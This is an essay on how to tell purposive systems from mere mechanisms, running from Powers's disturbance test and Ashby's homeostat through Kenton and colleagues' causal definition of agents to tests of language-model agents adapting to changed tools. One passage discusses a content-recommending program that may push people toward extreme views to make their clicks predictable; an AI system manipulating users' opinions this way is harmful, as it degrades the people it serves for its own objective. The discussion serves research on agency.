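The engineer William Powers, in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), described a test that uses disturbances. He held that organisms act to keep what they sense in some preferred state, so an investigator can look for a goal by looking for a variable that the system protects. The test has five steps:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
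2. Disturb that variable, and work out how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Compare this with how far it actually moves. If the two agree, the guess is wrong.
4. If it moves much less, find the action that opposed the disturbance, and check that the system has to sense the variable in order to control it.
5. Revise the guess and repeat until no better one turns up.

In the earlier thermostat example, room temperature passes the test. A 10-degree drop outdoors cools the room by 1 degree instead of 10 because the heating increases. Fuel use therefore rises, so the hypothesis that the thermostat keeps it steady fails.

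*The Things We Do* applies the test to a Mr. Smith walking down the street. If we think he is going to buy a newspaper, we can tell him that the corner store has sold out but a vending machine in the other direction still has some. Turning around would support our guess. If we think he is out for exercise, we can offer him a ride. He might decline because he wants the exercise or just because he dislikes riding with strangers, so one disturbance is rarely enough to identify his purpose.

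In the first of Powers's experiments, a practiced subject used a handle to keep a short bar of light, the cursor, level with a row of dots on a screen. A computer set the cursor's position by adding a slowly changing random number, the disturbance, to the handle's position. The subject could see the cursor but not the random number. During a typical one-minute run, the cursor strayed from its target by only about 2 percent of full scale, while the handle's movements formed a mirror image of the disturbance. Powers estimated the gain of the loop as at least 30, compared with 9 for the thermostat, so no more than about 3 percent of a slow disturbance remained uncorrected.

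On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), the strength of the correlation between the handle and the disturbance was usually above 0.99, while that between the handle and the cursor was usually below 0.1. Someone looking for the cause of the subject's movements among the things that correlated with them would have dismissed the cursor, even though it was the only thing the subject was responding to.

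Another experiment used the test to find out which goal a subject had chosen. The subject's handle moved two cursors in one direction and two in the other, while a separate random disturbance acted on each. The subject picked one cursor to hold still. For each cursor, Powers calculated how much it would vary if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated, and compared this with how much it did vary. On the resulting score, 0 means no control and a negative number means the subject's behavior steadied the cursor. Controlled cursors typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the others had no effect.

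People who only watch do much worse. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed viewers a video of two people holding pens in the ends of a knotted pair of rubber bands. One person moved a pen freely, while the other followed an instruction to keep the knot over a dot by moving a second pen the opposite way. None of the 102 viewers in the first study guessed the instruction, and only 13 percent of 203 different viewers did in the second. Some thought the second person was drawing a horse, a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. In a third study, 5 of 40 people told to watch the knot guessed correctly, compared with 4 of 39 told to watch the pen. The drawing was a side effect of holding the knot still. If the first person had moved differently, the drawing would have changed but the knot would have stayed over the dot. The viewers could not test this because they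 had no control over the first person's movements.

### Where rival guesses stay tied

The test can separate two guesses about what a system controls only if some disturbance affects one of the guessed variables and not the other. In the online demonstration *Detection of Intention*, three cars seem to follow a red one, but only one is following it and the other two happen to take the same path. A viewer cannot tell which car is following until they change the red car's path. Similarly, holding a candle under the thermostat's sensor would shut off the heater and let the room get cold. This would show that the thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor, and controls the room's temperature only while the two match.

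The investigator also has to think of the right variable. When Powers asked subjects to hold steady some aspect of the four cursors other than a single cursor's position, they could keep two cursors level with each other, or three in a straight line. He counted 16 such possibilities, although the handle could control only one at a time. Someone who tested only the four positions might have concluded that the subject wasn't controlling anything.

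Other guesses about a person's goal can't be narrowed to one because they are all correct. Mr. Smith may want the newspaper to check stock prices, and want the prices to plan his retirement. *The Things We Do* concludes that the answer to "What is he doing?" is usually a set of connected goals rather than a single one. If we told him the prices and he went home, we would learn why he wanted the newspaper, but it would still be true that he had been going to buy one.

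The exact setting of a control system is also partly a matter of convention. Powers defines it as the value the variable takes when there is no disturbance. The thermostat's rule fits a setting of either 20 or 19 degrees. This definition gives 20 if "no disturbance" means 20 degrees outdoors, and 19 if it means 10 degrees outdoors. If the gain were 99, the two answers would be 20 and 19.9, so the choice matters less when control is better.

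The marble shows that the second step also depends on a choice. Suppose a push would send it 5 inches across a flat table, but in the bowl it goes up 1 inch and rolls back. An investigator who predicts its motion from the flat table will conclude that something opposed the push, but one who includes the slope of the bowl will find that the marble moves exactly as expected. A better reason to exclude the marble is that it has no sensor to cover.

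In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby accepted that one may describe any stable system as goal-seeking, including a pendulum that returns to the center. He thought researchers needed to explain how a brain can become stable again after a change makes its old way of behaving harmful.

### Reversing the effect of an action

Suppose someone rewires the thermostat so that every degree of heating becomes a degree of cooling. It is 10 degrees outdoors and 19 in the room. The rule 9(20 − *y*) gives 9, so the room starts cooling toward 1 degree. At 15 degrees, the rule gives 45, and the room is cooling toward −35. The feedback has become positive, so the temperature falls faster and faster until the cooler reaches full power. Ashby remarks that no one can set a limit to the temperatures of a wrongly assembled thermostat without considering such things as "the melting-point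 of its solder". The thermostat's rule never changes, even though following it now makes the room colder.

Less drastic changes in the effects of action do not show whether a rule is fixed. When the heater lost a third of its power, feedback made up for most of the loss without changing the rule. In another of Powers's experiments, the handle moved the cursor up to three times as strongly in some positions as in others, and most subjects noticed nothing. He then made the handle work backward over a small part of its range. A few subjects complained that it was broken, but they quickly moved it past the reversed part to where it worked normally. A computer simulation of a simple control system did the same, so the subjects' success is not evidence that they had learned a new rule.

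A complete reversal is a stricter test, and some animals fail it. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could catch up with it. For the other 20, it moved twice as far as they did, so they could reach it only by walking away.

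Each chick had 100 trials over ten days. Chicks with the slower cup reached it in 94 percent of trials when their visible surroundings moved with it, and in 99 percent when the cup moved alone. With the faster cup, the figures were 22 and 35 percent. These chicks mostly chased the cup away, but one succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials by ignoring the cup and sidestepping until a piece of shiny tape above it was straight ahead. If this chick lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup away like the others. When the cup stayed still, every group succeeded in at least 96 percent of trials.

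The chicks were plainly trying to reach the food. If we required a system to find a new rule within 100 trials of a reversal, we would have to say that most of the chicks had no such goal. Adapting to a reversal is therefore too strict a requirement for purposive behavior in general, though it may show something more than ordinary feedback.

### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby built a machine that could recover from a reversal of its controls. He started from essential variables, his term for those an animal must keep within certain limits to stay alive. Cutting a man's hair from 4 inches to 1 does him no harm, but a drop in his systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 will soon kill him. Ashby defined behavior as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits.

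The machine, called the homeostat, has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the others a current proportional to how far its magnet has turned from the center, and the currents it receives turn its own magnet. The unit's settings determine how strongly and in which direction each current turns the magnet. The magnets' positions represent the essential variables, with limits at about 45 degrees from the center.

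When a magnet passes its limit, a switch in that unit steps to the next of 25 positions, which changes the unit's settings to values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back within the limit. The four switches have 390,625 combinations of positions. Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable because it changes its settings until its variables stay within their limits.

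He first reversed a connection in a single unit that fed its output back to itself. The magnet swung past its limit, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back to the center. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked.

With two units, he reversed the effect of the first magnet on the second. Pushing the second magnet had previously moved the first in the same direction, but after the switch stepped, the same push moved it in the opposite direction. The machine had reversed the second magnet's effect on the first, which compensated for his change.

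Ashby also joined two magnets with a glass fiber so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The fiber made the machine unstable, and the switches stepped until it was stable again. When he lifted the fiber away, the machine became unstable, so the new settings were stable only with the fiber in place.

Unlike a thermostat, the homeostat can therefore recover when its controls are reversed. Ashby compares it with an automatic pilot connected backward to the ailerons, the flaps that roll an airplane. The automatic pilot would increase any roll until the airplane crashed. A homeostat connected the same way would also increase the roll at first, but would then change its settings until it found some that leveled the airplane.

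However, a system does not always need a new rule to adapt. When Ashby repeatedly reversed a connection and restored it, the homeostat eventually reached a setting that was stable in both conditions, and further reversals no longer moved the switch. If we counted only changes of rule as adaptation, the machine would no longer count as adaptive once it had a rule that worked in both conditions.

### Random search and adapting for a reason

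Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes the mechanism as a random search for a configuration that achieves a goal. One could object that this isn't really a search, because the switch moves to the next position whether or not the new setting will steady the magnets.

But the setting does *remain* because it steadies the magnets. If it had not, a magnet would have passed its limit and the switch would have stepped again. Ashby compares this with natural selection, and argues that "aimless change can lead to adaptation" if an active process rejects the bad results and keeps the good ones. The effects of the settings therefore explain why the homeostat ends up with a stable one, but the order of the random numbers determines which one.

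This resembles Wright's formula, which also applied, wrongly, to the rock that stays in the pipe because it blocks the water. If the rock let the water past and came loose, nothing would try other rocks until one fitted. The homeostat, by contrast, has a mechanism that replaces settings when they fail, so with different connections it would have ended up with different settings.

The homeostat does not adapt for a reason, if that means choosing a rule on evidence that it will work. But that standard would also exclude much animal learning, at least in its early stages. Ashby describes a rat in a box with an electrified floor, where pressing a pedal stops the shocks. At first the rat jumps, squeals and bites the floor until it happens to press the pedal. After about ten trials, it usually goes straight there. The rat's first success is as accidental as the homeostat's, but the rat benefits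 from it the next time. The homeostat usually loses its old settings when it adapts to new conditions, so it has to start again if the old conditions return.

Random search can also take far too long. Ashby imagines a machine that tries ten settings a second, each with a one-in-ten chance of being stable in any given environment. On average, it would take about a minute and a half to find a setting that is stable in three environments, but 3.2 billion centuries to find one that is stable in twenty. Saying that a system *would* adapt therefore means little unless we also say how much time it has.

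The result also depends on what we count as the rule. Ashby points out that if we include the switch positions among the variables, the homeostat follows a single permanent law, just as the thermostat does. It acquires new rules only if we treat the switches as changing the rule. The switches can be reversed too. If someone rewired them to step when the magnets were near the center and stay put when the magnets were past their limits, the homeostat would abandon every good setting and keep the first bad one. It could not correct for this change, just as the thermostat cannot correct for a reversed heater.

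## Agents defined in causal models by adaptation of their policies

Ashby's homeostat counts as acquiring new rules only if an investigator treats its switches as changing its rule. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022; journal version 2023) informally defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for acting) if its actions had different effects. To apply this adaptation criterion, the paper's causal models represent a system's policy separately from the behavior it produces.

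The idea behind this definition comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit. If the firm learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different amount. The rock in the pipe fits perfectly but would not adapt like this, since it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

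Requiring adaptation also keeps the definition from counting everything as an agent. Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred outcomes, and expect the agent to choose whatever gives the highest number on average. As Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, any behavior is optimal if the function assigns every outcome the same number, so even a rock maximizes its utility. To set these cases aside, they call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior would differ between at least two ways the rest of the system might work.

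### The mouse on the ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

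A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. Or it can slip to the left when the cheese happens to be on the left, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Its chance of success is therefore

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.70.

Choosing left succeeds in the remaining cases, with a probability of 0.30.

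Suppose the experimenter then starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, so that *q* falls to 0.1. Choosing right succeeds with probability 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30, and choosing left with probability 0.70. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will switch to the left.

Changing the ice can have the same effect. If *q* stays at 0.9 but *p* falls to 0.25, the mouse usually slides the opposite way from its choice. Choosing right again gives 0.30, so the mouse should step left to slide right. A mouse that always headed for the side where the cheese usually was would adapt when the cheese moved but not when the ice changed.

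Some changes give the mouse no reason to switch. The difference between the chance of success when choosing right and an even chance is

2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½).

Going right is therefore the better choice when *p* and *q* are both above one half or both below it. Reducing *q* from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.55, but going right is still better. An experimenter who tried only this change would see no adaptation, even in a perfectly rational mouse.

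### Rules as variables

An ordinary causal model of the mouse has three variables. The mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. In this model, *p* and *q* are fixed numbers. Kenton and colleagues turn them into variables by giving each ordinary variable exactly one mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of getting the cheese is where the experimenter tends to put it, and the mechanism of the choice is the mouse's policy.

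An experimenter can now intervene on either a variable or its mechanism. Picking up the mouse on one trial and setting it down on the right changes its position, but the ice stays just as slippery. The mouse has already settled on a policy and cannot adapt it to this change. Treating the floor so that the mouse slips less on every trial changes the mechanism, and the mouse can adapt its policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which developed models of this kind for games with several players, represents interventions made before the players select their policies as interventions on mechanisms, and those made afterward as interventions on ordinary variables.

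Researchers who build causal models commonly assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others as they were. For example, the physical law relating air temperature to altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. According to Kenton and colleagues, this assumption fails where there are agents. Treating the floor can change the mouse's policy, so the model includes an arrow from the mechanism for the mouse's position to its policy. When they apply their method to a chain in which one variable causes a second and the second causes a third, with no arrows between mechanisms, it finds no agents.

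The arrow runs from the mechanism of a later event, the mouse's landing on a square, to the mechanism of an earlier one, its choice. The ice is slippery before the mouse moves, so this is not backward causation. Similarly, in Wright's formula, the tendency of a behavior to bring about its goal exists before the behavior occurs.

### Telling ends from means

The mouse adapts to changes in both the ice and the placement of the cheese, but it wants the cheese, and its position is only a means of getting it. To express this difference, Kenton and colleagues single out certain arrows between mechanisms, which they call terminal. Suppose that the policy behind an action responds to the mechanism of an outcome. The arrow from that mechanism to the policy is terminal if it passes two tests:

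- The policy still responds when the experimenter stops the *outcome* from affecting anything else.
- The policy no longer responds when the experimenter stops the *action* from affecting anything else.

The experimenter stops these effects by changing mechanisms, so the agent has a chance to adapt to the new situation.

Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so the arrow from its mechanism automatically passes the test on the outcome. To stop the mouse's choice from having effects, the experimenter could put the mouse on a random square whatever it chose. The mouse would then have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved, so the arrow is terminal. The arrow from the mechanism of the mouse's position is not terminal, because the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice if the experimenter handed out cheese at random, wherever the mouse stood. If the model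 also included the mouse's hunger, getting the cheese might turn out to be a means as well.

The marble in the bowl fails the test on the action. Tilting the bowl changes the marble's direction, much as moving the ship changes the torpedo's. But if walls made the marble stop in the same place whichever way it set off, tilting the bowl would still change its direction, so the direction does not depend on where it leads. The test is demanding, because a mouse that kept turning toward the smell of cheese after its choices had stopped affecting the outcome would also fail.

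Arrows that are not terminal can also be important. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends content and may push people toward extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. But if the designers fit that model to records of past users, it will reflect how recommendations change people's opinions. A change in how opinions respond to recommendations would then alter the model, and through it the program's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the program may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, as a means to predicted clicks, which a diagram without mechanism variables would not reveal.

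### From experiments to a list of agents

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into two algorithms. Algorithm 1 finds the arrows. For each ordered pair of variables, the experimenter changes the first, holds all variables outside the pair fixed, and checks whether the second responds. The model of the mouse has three ordinary variables and three mechanism variables, so there are 30 such checks. The experimenter then tests whether each arrow between mechanisms is terminal.

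Algorithm 2 uses the terminal arrows to label the ordinary variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of it. A utility is something an agent values for its own sake. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The result is a game graph, a diagram of what each agent decides, what it values, and what it knows when deciding. For the mouse, the choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and position is a chance variable.

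In a common type of learning program, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor improves its policy according to the critic's predictions, while the critic adjusts its predictions to match the actual reward. If an experimenter changes how actions affect the surroundings but holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor's best policy stays the same, because its utility is the critic's prediction. If the experimenter instead holds the actor's policy fixed, the critic's best rule changes, because the same actions now bring different rewards. The algorithms therefore find two agents, and neither has the reward itself as its utility.

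Together, however, the actor and the critic do seem to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a less detailed graph can represent them as a single reward-seeking agent. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this graph agrees with the detailed one on the effects of the relevant interventions. They also proved that, under certain conditions, grouping parts whose mechanisms never respond to anything, such as the rocks in a pile, cannot produce a non-trivial agent.

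Carrying out the whole procedure could take a very long time. To establish that there is no arrow between two variables, the experimenter has to try every combination of values of the others, and each additional variable at least doubles the number of combinations. In the discussion of an online summary by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, but that is only how fast the number of pairs grows. Tom Everitt, a coauthor of the paper, wrote that automatic detection of agents was never the main purpose. He thought it more important that someone could run the experiment in principle, because this makes it clearer what a claim about agents means.

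### The assumptions and the theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms give the right answer under five assumptions:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, causal paths from its decisions to its utilities connect them all, and no such path connects one agent's decisions to another agent's utilities in a way that would merge the two.
2. Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, given the policies of the others.
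3. An agent that has several equally good policies always uses the same order of preference to choose between them, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

By Theorem 1, if a system is a game that meets these assumptions, the algorithms will recover its game graph exactly. The mouse illustrates the part of the proof about decisions. The experimenter first removes the ice and always puts the cheese on the right, so the mouse chooses right. When the experimenter always puts the cheese on the left, the mouse chooses left, so its policy has responded to the cheese's placement. If its choice then stops affecting its position, all policies are equally good, and the mouse keeps to its favorite one wherever the cheese is. The arrow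 is therefore terminal, and the algorithms correctly label the choice a decision. The same reasoning works for longer paths, because the experimenter can make each variable on the path copy the one before it.

The proof also has to show that the algorithms do not label anything a utility or a decision by mistake. If a variable is not a utility, then once the experimenter has stopped it from affecting anything else, changing its mechanism makes no difference to anything an agent values. No agent changes its policy, so the algorithms don't label the variable a utility. For a variable that is not a decision, the proof relies on the fourth assumption, that no terminal arrow leads into its mechanism.

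The theorem therefore shows that the algorithms recover the agents in a system already known to be a game in which only decisions respond in the required way, but not that whatever passes the tests is an agent. Similarly, one could prove that a metal detector finds every coin in a field, and nothing else, by assuming that the coins are the only metal there. The proof would be valid, but something other than a coin could still set off the detector in another field.

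Algorithm 2 will still find a decision without the five assumptions if weaker conditions hold. The model must include something the agent values, or a step toward it, that is important enough to shape the agent's behavior. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. But Kenton and colleagues warn that the algorithm "may generate false positives" under these conditions.

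A stream might count as an agent under this definition. Suppose it divides around an island, and the water in the steeper channel runs faster and wears that channel deeper, gradually drawing in most of the flow. If someone makes the other channel steeper, the stream will eventually move over to it. If someone instead makes the water run equally fast in both channels, changing that shared speed will not move the stream from one to the other. The stream's route adapts to speed only when the route affects speed, so by these tests the stream chooses its route in order to run fast.

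The assumption that agents always choose the best policy would exclude the stream, since a deep old channel may keep the water even when the other is slightly steeper. But real mice do not always choose the best policy either. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues state the result more cautiously. If one variable's mechanism adapts to another's, the first variable may be a decision and the second a utility, but refined versions of this condition are necessary and sufficient only if the agents are ideal game-theoretic players.

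Kenton and colleagues offer the criterion as a definition, so a defender could reply that anything that passes is an agent, including the stream. But the theorem then gives the definition no independent support, and we have to judge it as we did the earlier criteria, by whether it classifies clear cases correctly. If a stream really does behave in this way, it counts against the definition.

The fifth assumption is difficult to meet in practice because it requires the experimenter to be able to impose any policy on the mouse, and any relationship between the mouse's position and the cheese. In a critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov argues that a mechanism is a product of the modeler's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and people observe it only through the variable it governs. The paper itself similarly advises modelers to include a variable only if it is clear how to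 measure and intervene on it, and the same applies to the variable's mechanism. The slipperiness of a floor easily meets this standard, but the way a person forms opinions might not.

### Two cases the algorithms get wrong

The assumption about separate agents excludes some ordinary situations, and Kenton and colleagues report two in which the algorithms fail. In one, a robot helps a person, and both have the same utility, which depends on the person's preferences. Only the person knows these preferences, so the robot has to learn about them by observing what the person does. The method correctly identifies the decisions as goal-directed, but Algorithm 2 wrongly assigns them all to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues think that Algorithm 1 finds the correct arrows and that the mistake comes from grouping decisions by shared utilities.

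The other failure is more serious for a criterion of purpose, because the algorithms miss a decision altogether. It can occur when an agent's choice does not directly affect what the agent values. Suppose a host chooses the food for a dinner but won't eat any of it, and a guest chooses the wine they will both drink. The guest wants the wine to suit the food and knows the host's habits, but won't see the menu beforehand. A host who prefers white wine might make a habit of serving fish so that the guest will bring white.

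The host acts for a purpose, but the method checks the host's policy while holding the guest's policy fixed. If the guest will bring red wine regardless, fish is no better for the host than beef, so the host has no reason to change policy. Algorithm 2 therefore labels both the host's choice and the host's enjoyment as chance variables. The host's policy does affect the wine, through its effect on the guest's policy, but the assumptions rule out agents that take advantage of this. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to do so.

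### Does the mouse have to be aware of the change?

The firm adapts its price only if it finds out about its customers, and the mouse switches sides only if it is aware that the cheese has moved. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) includes this condition by defining agents as systems that would adapt "if they were aware" that their decisions had different effects. The condition seems to bring back belief, much as Bennett had to add an animal's information to his law. It could also excuse any failure to adapt. If the mouse keeps going right, a defender can say that it hadn't noticed the change. Someone could equally claim that the rock would have been a different size if it had been aware of the wider pipe.

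*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* interprets the condition functionally, as concerning how the system works and not what it experiences. The mouse therefore does not need to be conscious, but an investigator still needs a way to tell whether it is aware.

Kenton and colleagues use repeated trials to distinguish a change to a mechanism from a change to an ordinary variable. The experimenter puts the mouse in the same three squares on each trial, and the mouse can adapt its policy only from earlier trials. To change the mechanism, the experimenter sets *q* to 0.1 on every trial, then measures the policy over many trials after the mouse has finished learning. Changing a single trial after that is an intervention on an ordinary variable, and the mouse cannot adapt to it.

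They work through a smaller case, known as a bandit problem after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A player repeatedly chooses between several arms, each of which pays out with its own probability. The arm the player pulls in round 1, and whether it pays, affect the player's policy in round 2. Since the probabilities affect the payout in round 1, they also affect the policy in round 2. The model then changes in two steps:

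1. Kenton and colleagues leave out the pull and the payout of round 1. An arrow now runs directly from the probabilities in round 1 to the policy in round 2.
2. They merge the mechanisms of the two rounds. Changing the probabilities now means changing them in both rounds, and observing the policy means observing it in round 2.

This produces an arrow from the probabilities to the policy, as with the mouse and the cheese. The arrow is terminal because the payout in round 2 affects nothing else in the model. The algorithms therefore label the pull a decision and the payout a utility.

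Suppose a player with two arms keeps the same arm after a win and switches after a loss. If the left arm always pays and the right arm never does, the player will pull the left arm in round 2, whichever arm they pulled first. If the experimenter swaps the arms' probabilities, the player will pull the right arm instead. The policy has adapted to the change, and we can describe how without mentioning belief. Being aware of a change here means only that outcomes produced by the change can affect later policy. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) takes a similar approach to games with several players, specifying which interventions are visible to each player.

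Repeated trials also rule out the excuse made for the rock. An experimenter can put it in a wider pipe a thousand times, and it will still be the same size. The excuse made for the mouse is harder to rule out, because Kenton and colleagues do not specify how many trials a system should get. They note that measuring a mechanism exactly would require infinitely many. Most of Hershberger's chicks still chased the food away after 100 trials, and the definition does not determine whether that was enough. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. An investigator could then report that a chick did not adapt within 100 trials, without deciding whether it ever would.

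The definition does not require beliefs, but a system that adapts broadly enough may have something like beliefs about what causes what. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) argues that a system must learn a causal model of its surroundings to have strong guarantees of doing well when they change. In a test on artificial data, the researchers recovered causal relationships by observing how such a system's policy changed. The argument does not cover a system that can adapt to only one kind of change, such as the player who keeps or switches arms.

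Whether that player's policy changes also depends on what counts as the policy. Over the whole series of rounds, the player follows the same rule, staying after a win and switching after a loss. The policy changes only if each round counts as a separate game. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. They describe a mouse that observes where the cheese is and goes there. The algorithms find an agent in this example only if the modeler labels some of the variables as mechanisms, although the causal structure is the same with or without the labels.

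Everitt replies to similar criticism that a repeated game provides a natural way to divide the variables, as in the bandit problem. This works well for a mouse in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides when a trial begins and ends, but less well for a mouse in a field, whose life is not divided into rounds. Leventov adds that people can change their policy in response to a single event, whereas the repeated game allows changes only between rounds.

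Commenting on the summary by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove would not change if heat became harmless tomorrow. Everitt answered that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world and therefore reflects an agentic decision by evolution.

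## Who adapts: the device, its designer or its training

In Everitt's view of the reflex, evolution adapts, not the spinal cord. Kenton and colleagues treat machines similarly. A thermostat keeps following its old rule when someone reverses its heater, so by itself it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed it differently. The thermostat and its designers together would have adapted, so this larger system is an agent.

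The same distinction applies to a neural network and the process that trains it. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts numbers in the network, called weights, so that rewarded actions become more common. A network trained in a maze with the cheese always on the right may learn to go right. If the cheese had been on the left, it would have learned to go left. Once the engineers stop training it, its weights stay the same even if the cheese moves. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but the finished policy, which is the trained network, generally isn't. People usually meet the criterion without an outside process adjusting them, because they change what they do when someone tells them that the consequences have changed.

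### Whether this puts the purpose in the wrong place

A thermostat can keep heating a room years after its designers have died. The claim that they would have built it differently is about the time before they built it, so no experiment on the finished device can test it. The claim about the network is easier to test, because engineers can train a second network in the altered maze and see what it learns.

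A more serious difficulty is that almost any artifact passes once we include its maker. A plumber who plugs a pipe with a rock would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. A carpenter would have given a chair longer legs for a higher table. These larger systems should pass, since plumbers and carpenters have purposes. But the thermostat and the chair both fail alone and pass with their makers, although only the thermostat does anything to keep a room warm. To tell them apart, we still need the feedback definition or something like it.

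The larger system can also have a different goal from the part that acts. The training process aimed at cheese, in the sense that moving the cheese during training would have changed the result, but the finished network goes to the right even when the cheese is on the left. Predicting its behavior in a new maze requires knowing what the network does, because the goal of its training could be misleading.

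Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but reply that simple agents "often derive much of their goal-directedness" from it. Including the process explains why the thermostat has a rule that suits heaters. It also treats identical devices alike. If a second thermostat came together by accident, neither device would be an agent by itself, and only the larger systems would differ. Defining plasticity by a device's history, in contrast, made two identical thermostats differ. But some goal-directedness may remain in the device itself, and the criterion has no way to measure how much.

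### Old habits and the time allowed

Suppose an old man has bought his bread at the same corner for forty years. The bakery moves across the square, but he can no longer remember new facts, so he keeps walking to the old corner however often his daughter corrects him. He is plainly walking there to get bread, but the criterion, strictly applied, implies that he isn't, because his policy does not adapt.

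A defender could answer that the verdict applies to one decision and one outcome, not the whole person. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that people may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others". The man still steps around puddles and puts on a coat when it is cold, so he is still an agent. This answer is reasonable, but the verdict on his walk to the bakery is still wrong.

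The defender could instead include the years when the man learned the route, since he would have learned a different one if the bakery had been elsewhere. His walk would then correctly count as purposive. But if past learning makes him an agent today, it is hard to see why past training doesn't make the network one too. He learned inside his own body, whereas the network's learning relied on a separate program that the engineers have since switched off. That difference has more to do with where we draw the boundary around the system than with how the behavior came about.

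Whether a system counts as adapting also depends on the time allowed, which Kenton and colleagues do not specify. Designers may need months to produce a new thermostat, and natural selection may need thousands of generations to alter a reflex. If engineers pause a network's training on Friday and resume it on Monday, the network adapts over the whole week but not during an hour on Saturday. A claim that something adapts is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the change, the system's boundary and the time allowed.

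### Adapting with fixed weights

A language-model agent can change its behavior even when the model's weights are frozen. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and a language-model agent is a program that lets the model use tools, such as a calendar. At each step, the program gives the model a transcript of its actions so far and their results, so a failure at step 10 can change what the model does at step 11. As with the player who stays after a win and switches after a loss, this counts as a change of policy only if each stretch of the run has its own policy.

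In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) tested whether such agents adapt. The agents had three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job, but only one group was reliable at a time. In each 90-turn session, the reliable group changed without warning after turn 15 and could change again after turns 40 and 65. In control sessions, it did not change again. Ye ran the schedule 16 times with each of four models.

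After turn 40, DeepSeek-v4-pro ignored the working tools in 6 percent of turns when nothing had changed, and in 34 percent when the reliable group had changed to one that had never worked before. In some runs, the model had settled on one group early and kept using it after it stopped working. GPT-5.5 did better, completing 87 percent of its tasks after the same change, compared with 98 percent in the control. It did so by trying several groups, and only a quarter of its calls went to the one that worked. Even in the control, about half its calls went to other groups. A habit of trying everything can keep working after many changes without a new rule, like the homeostat setting that was stable in both conditions.

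Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. On a scale where 1 means every call after every change went to the working group, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two models barely improved. The two stronger models could therefore follow the changes closely, but did so only when a person supplied the rule for switching.

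A harder test changes how the best action depends on the situation. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, gave eight models 256 tasks in which a hidden rule determined which of four actions was best in each case. Partway through, one factor in the rule was replaced by another, and the effect of a different factor was reversed. The models could try out cases of their own before choosing. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 8.1.

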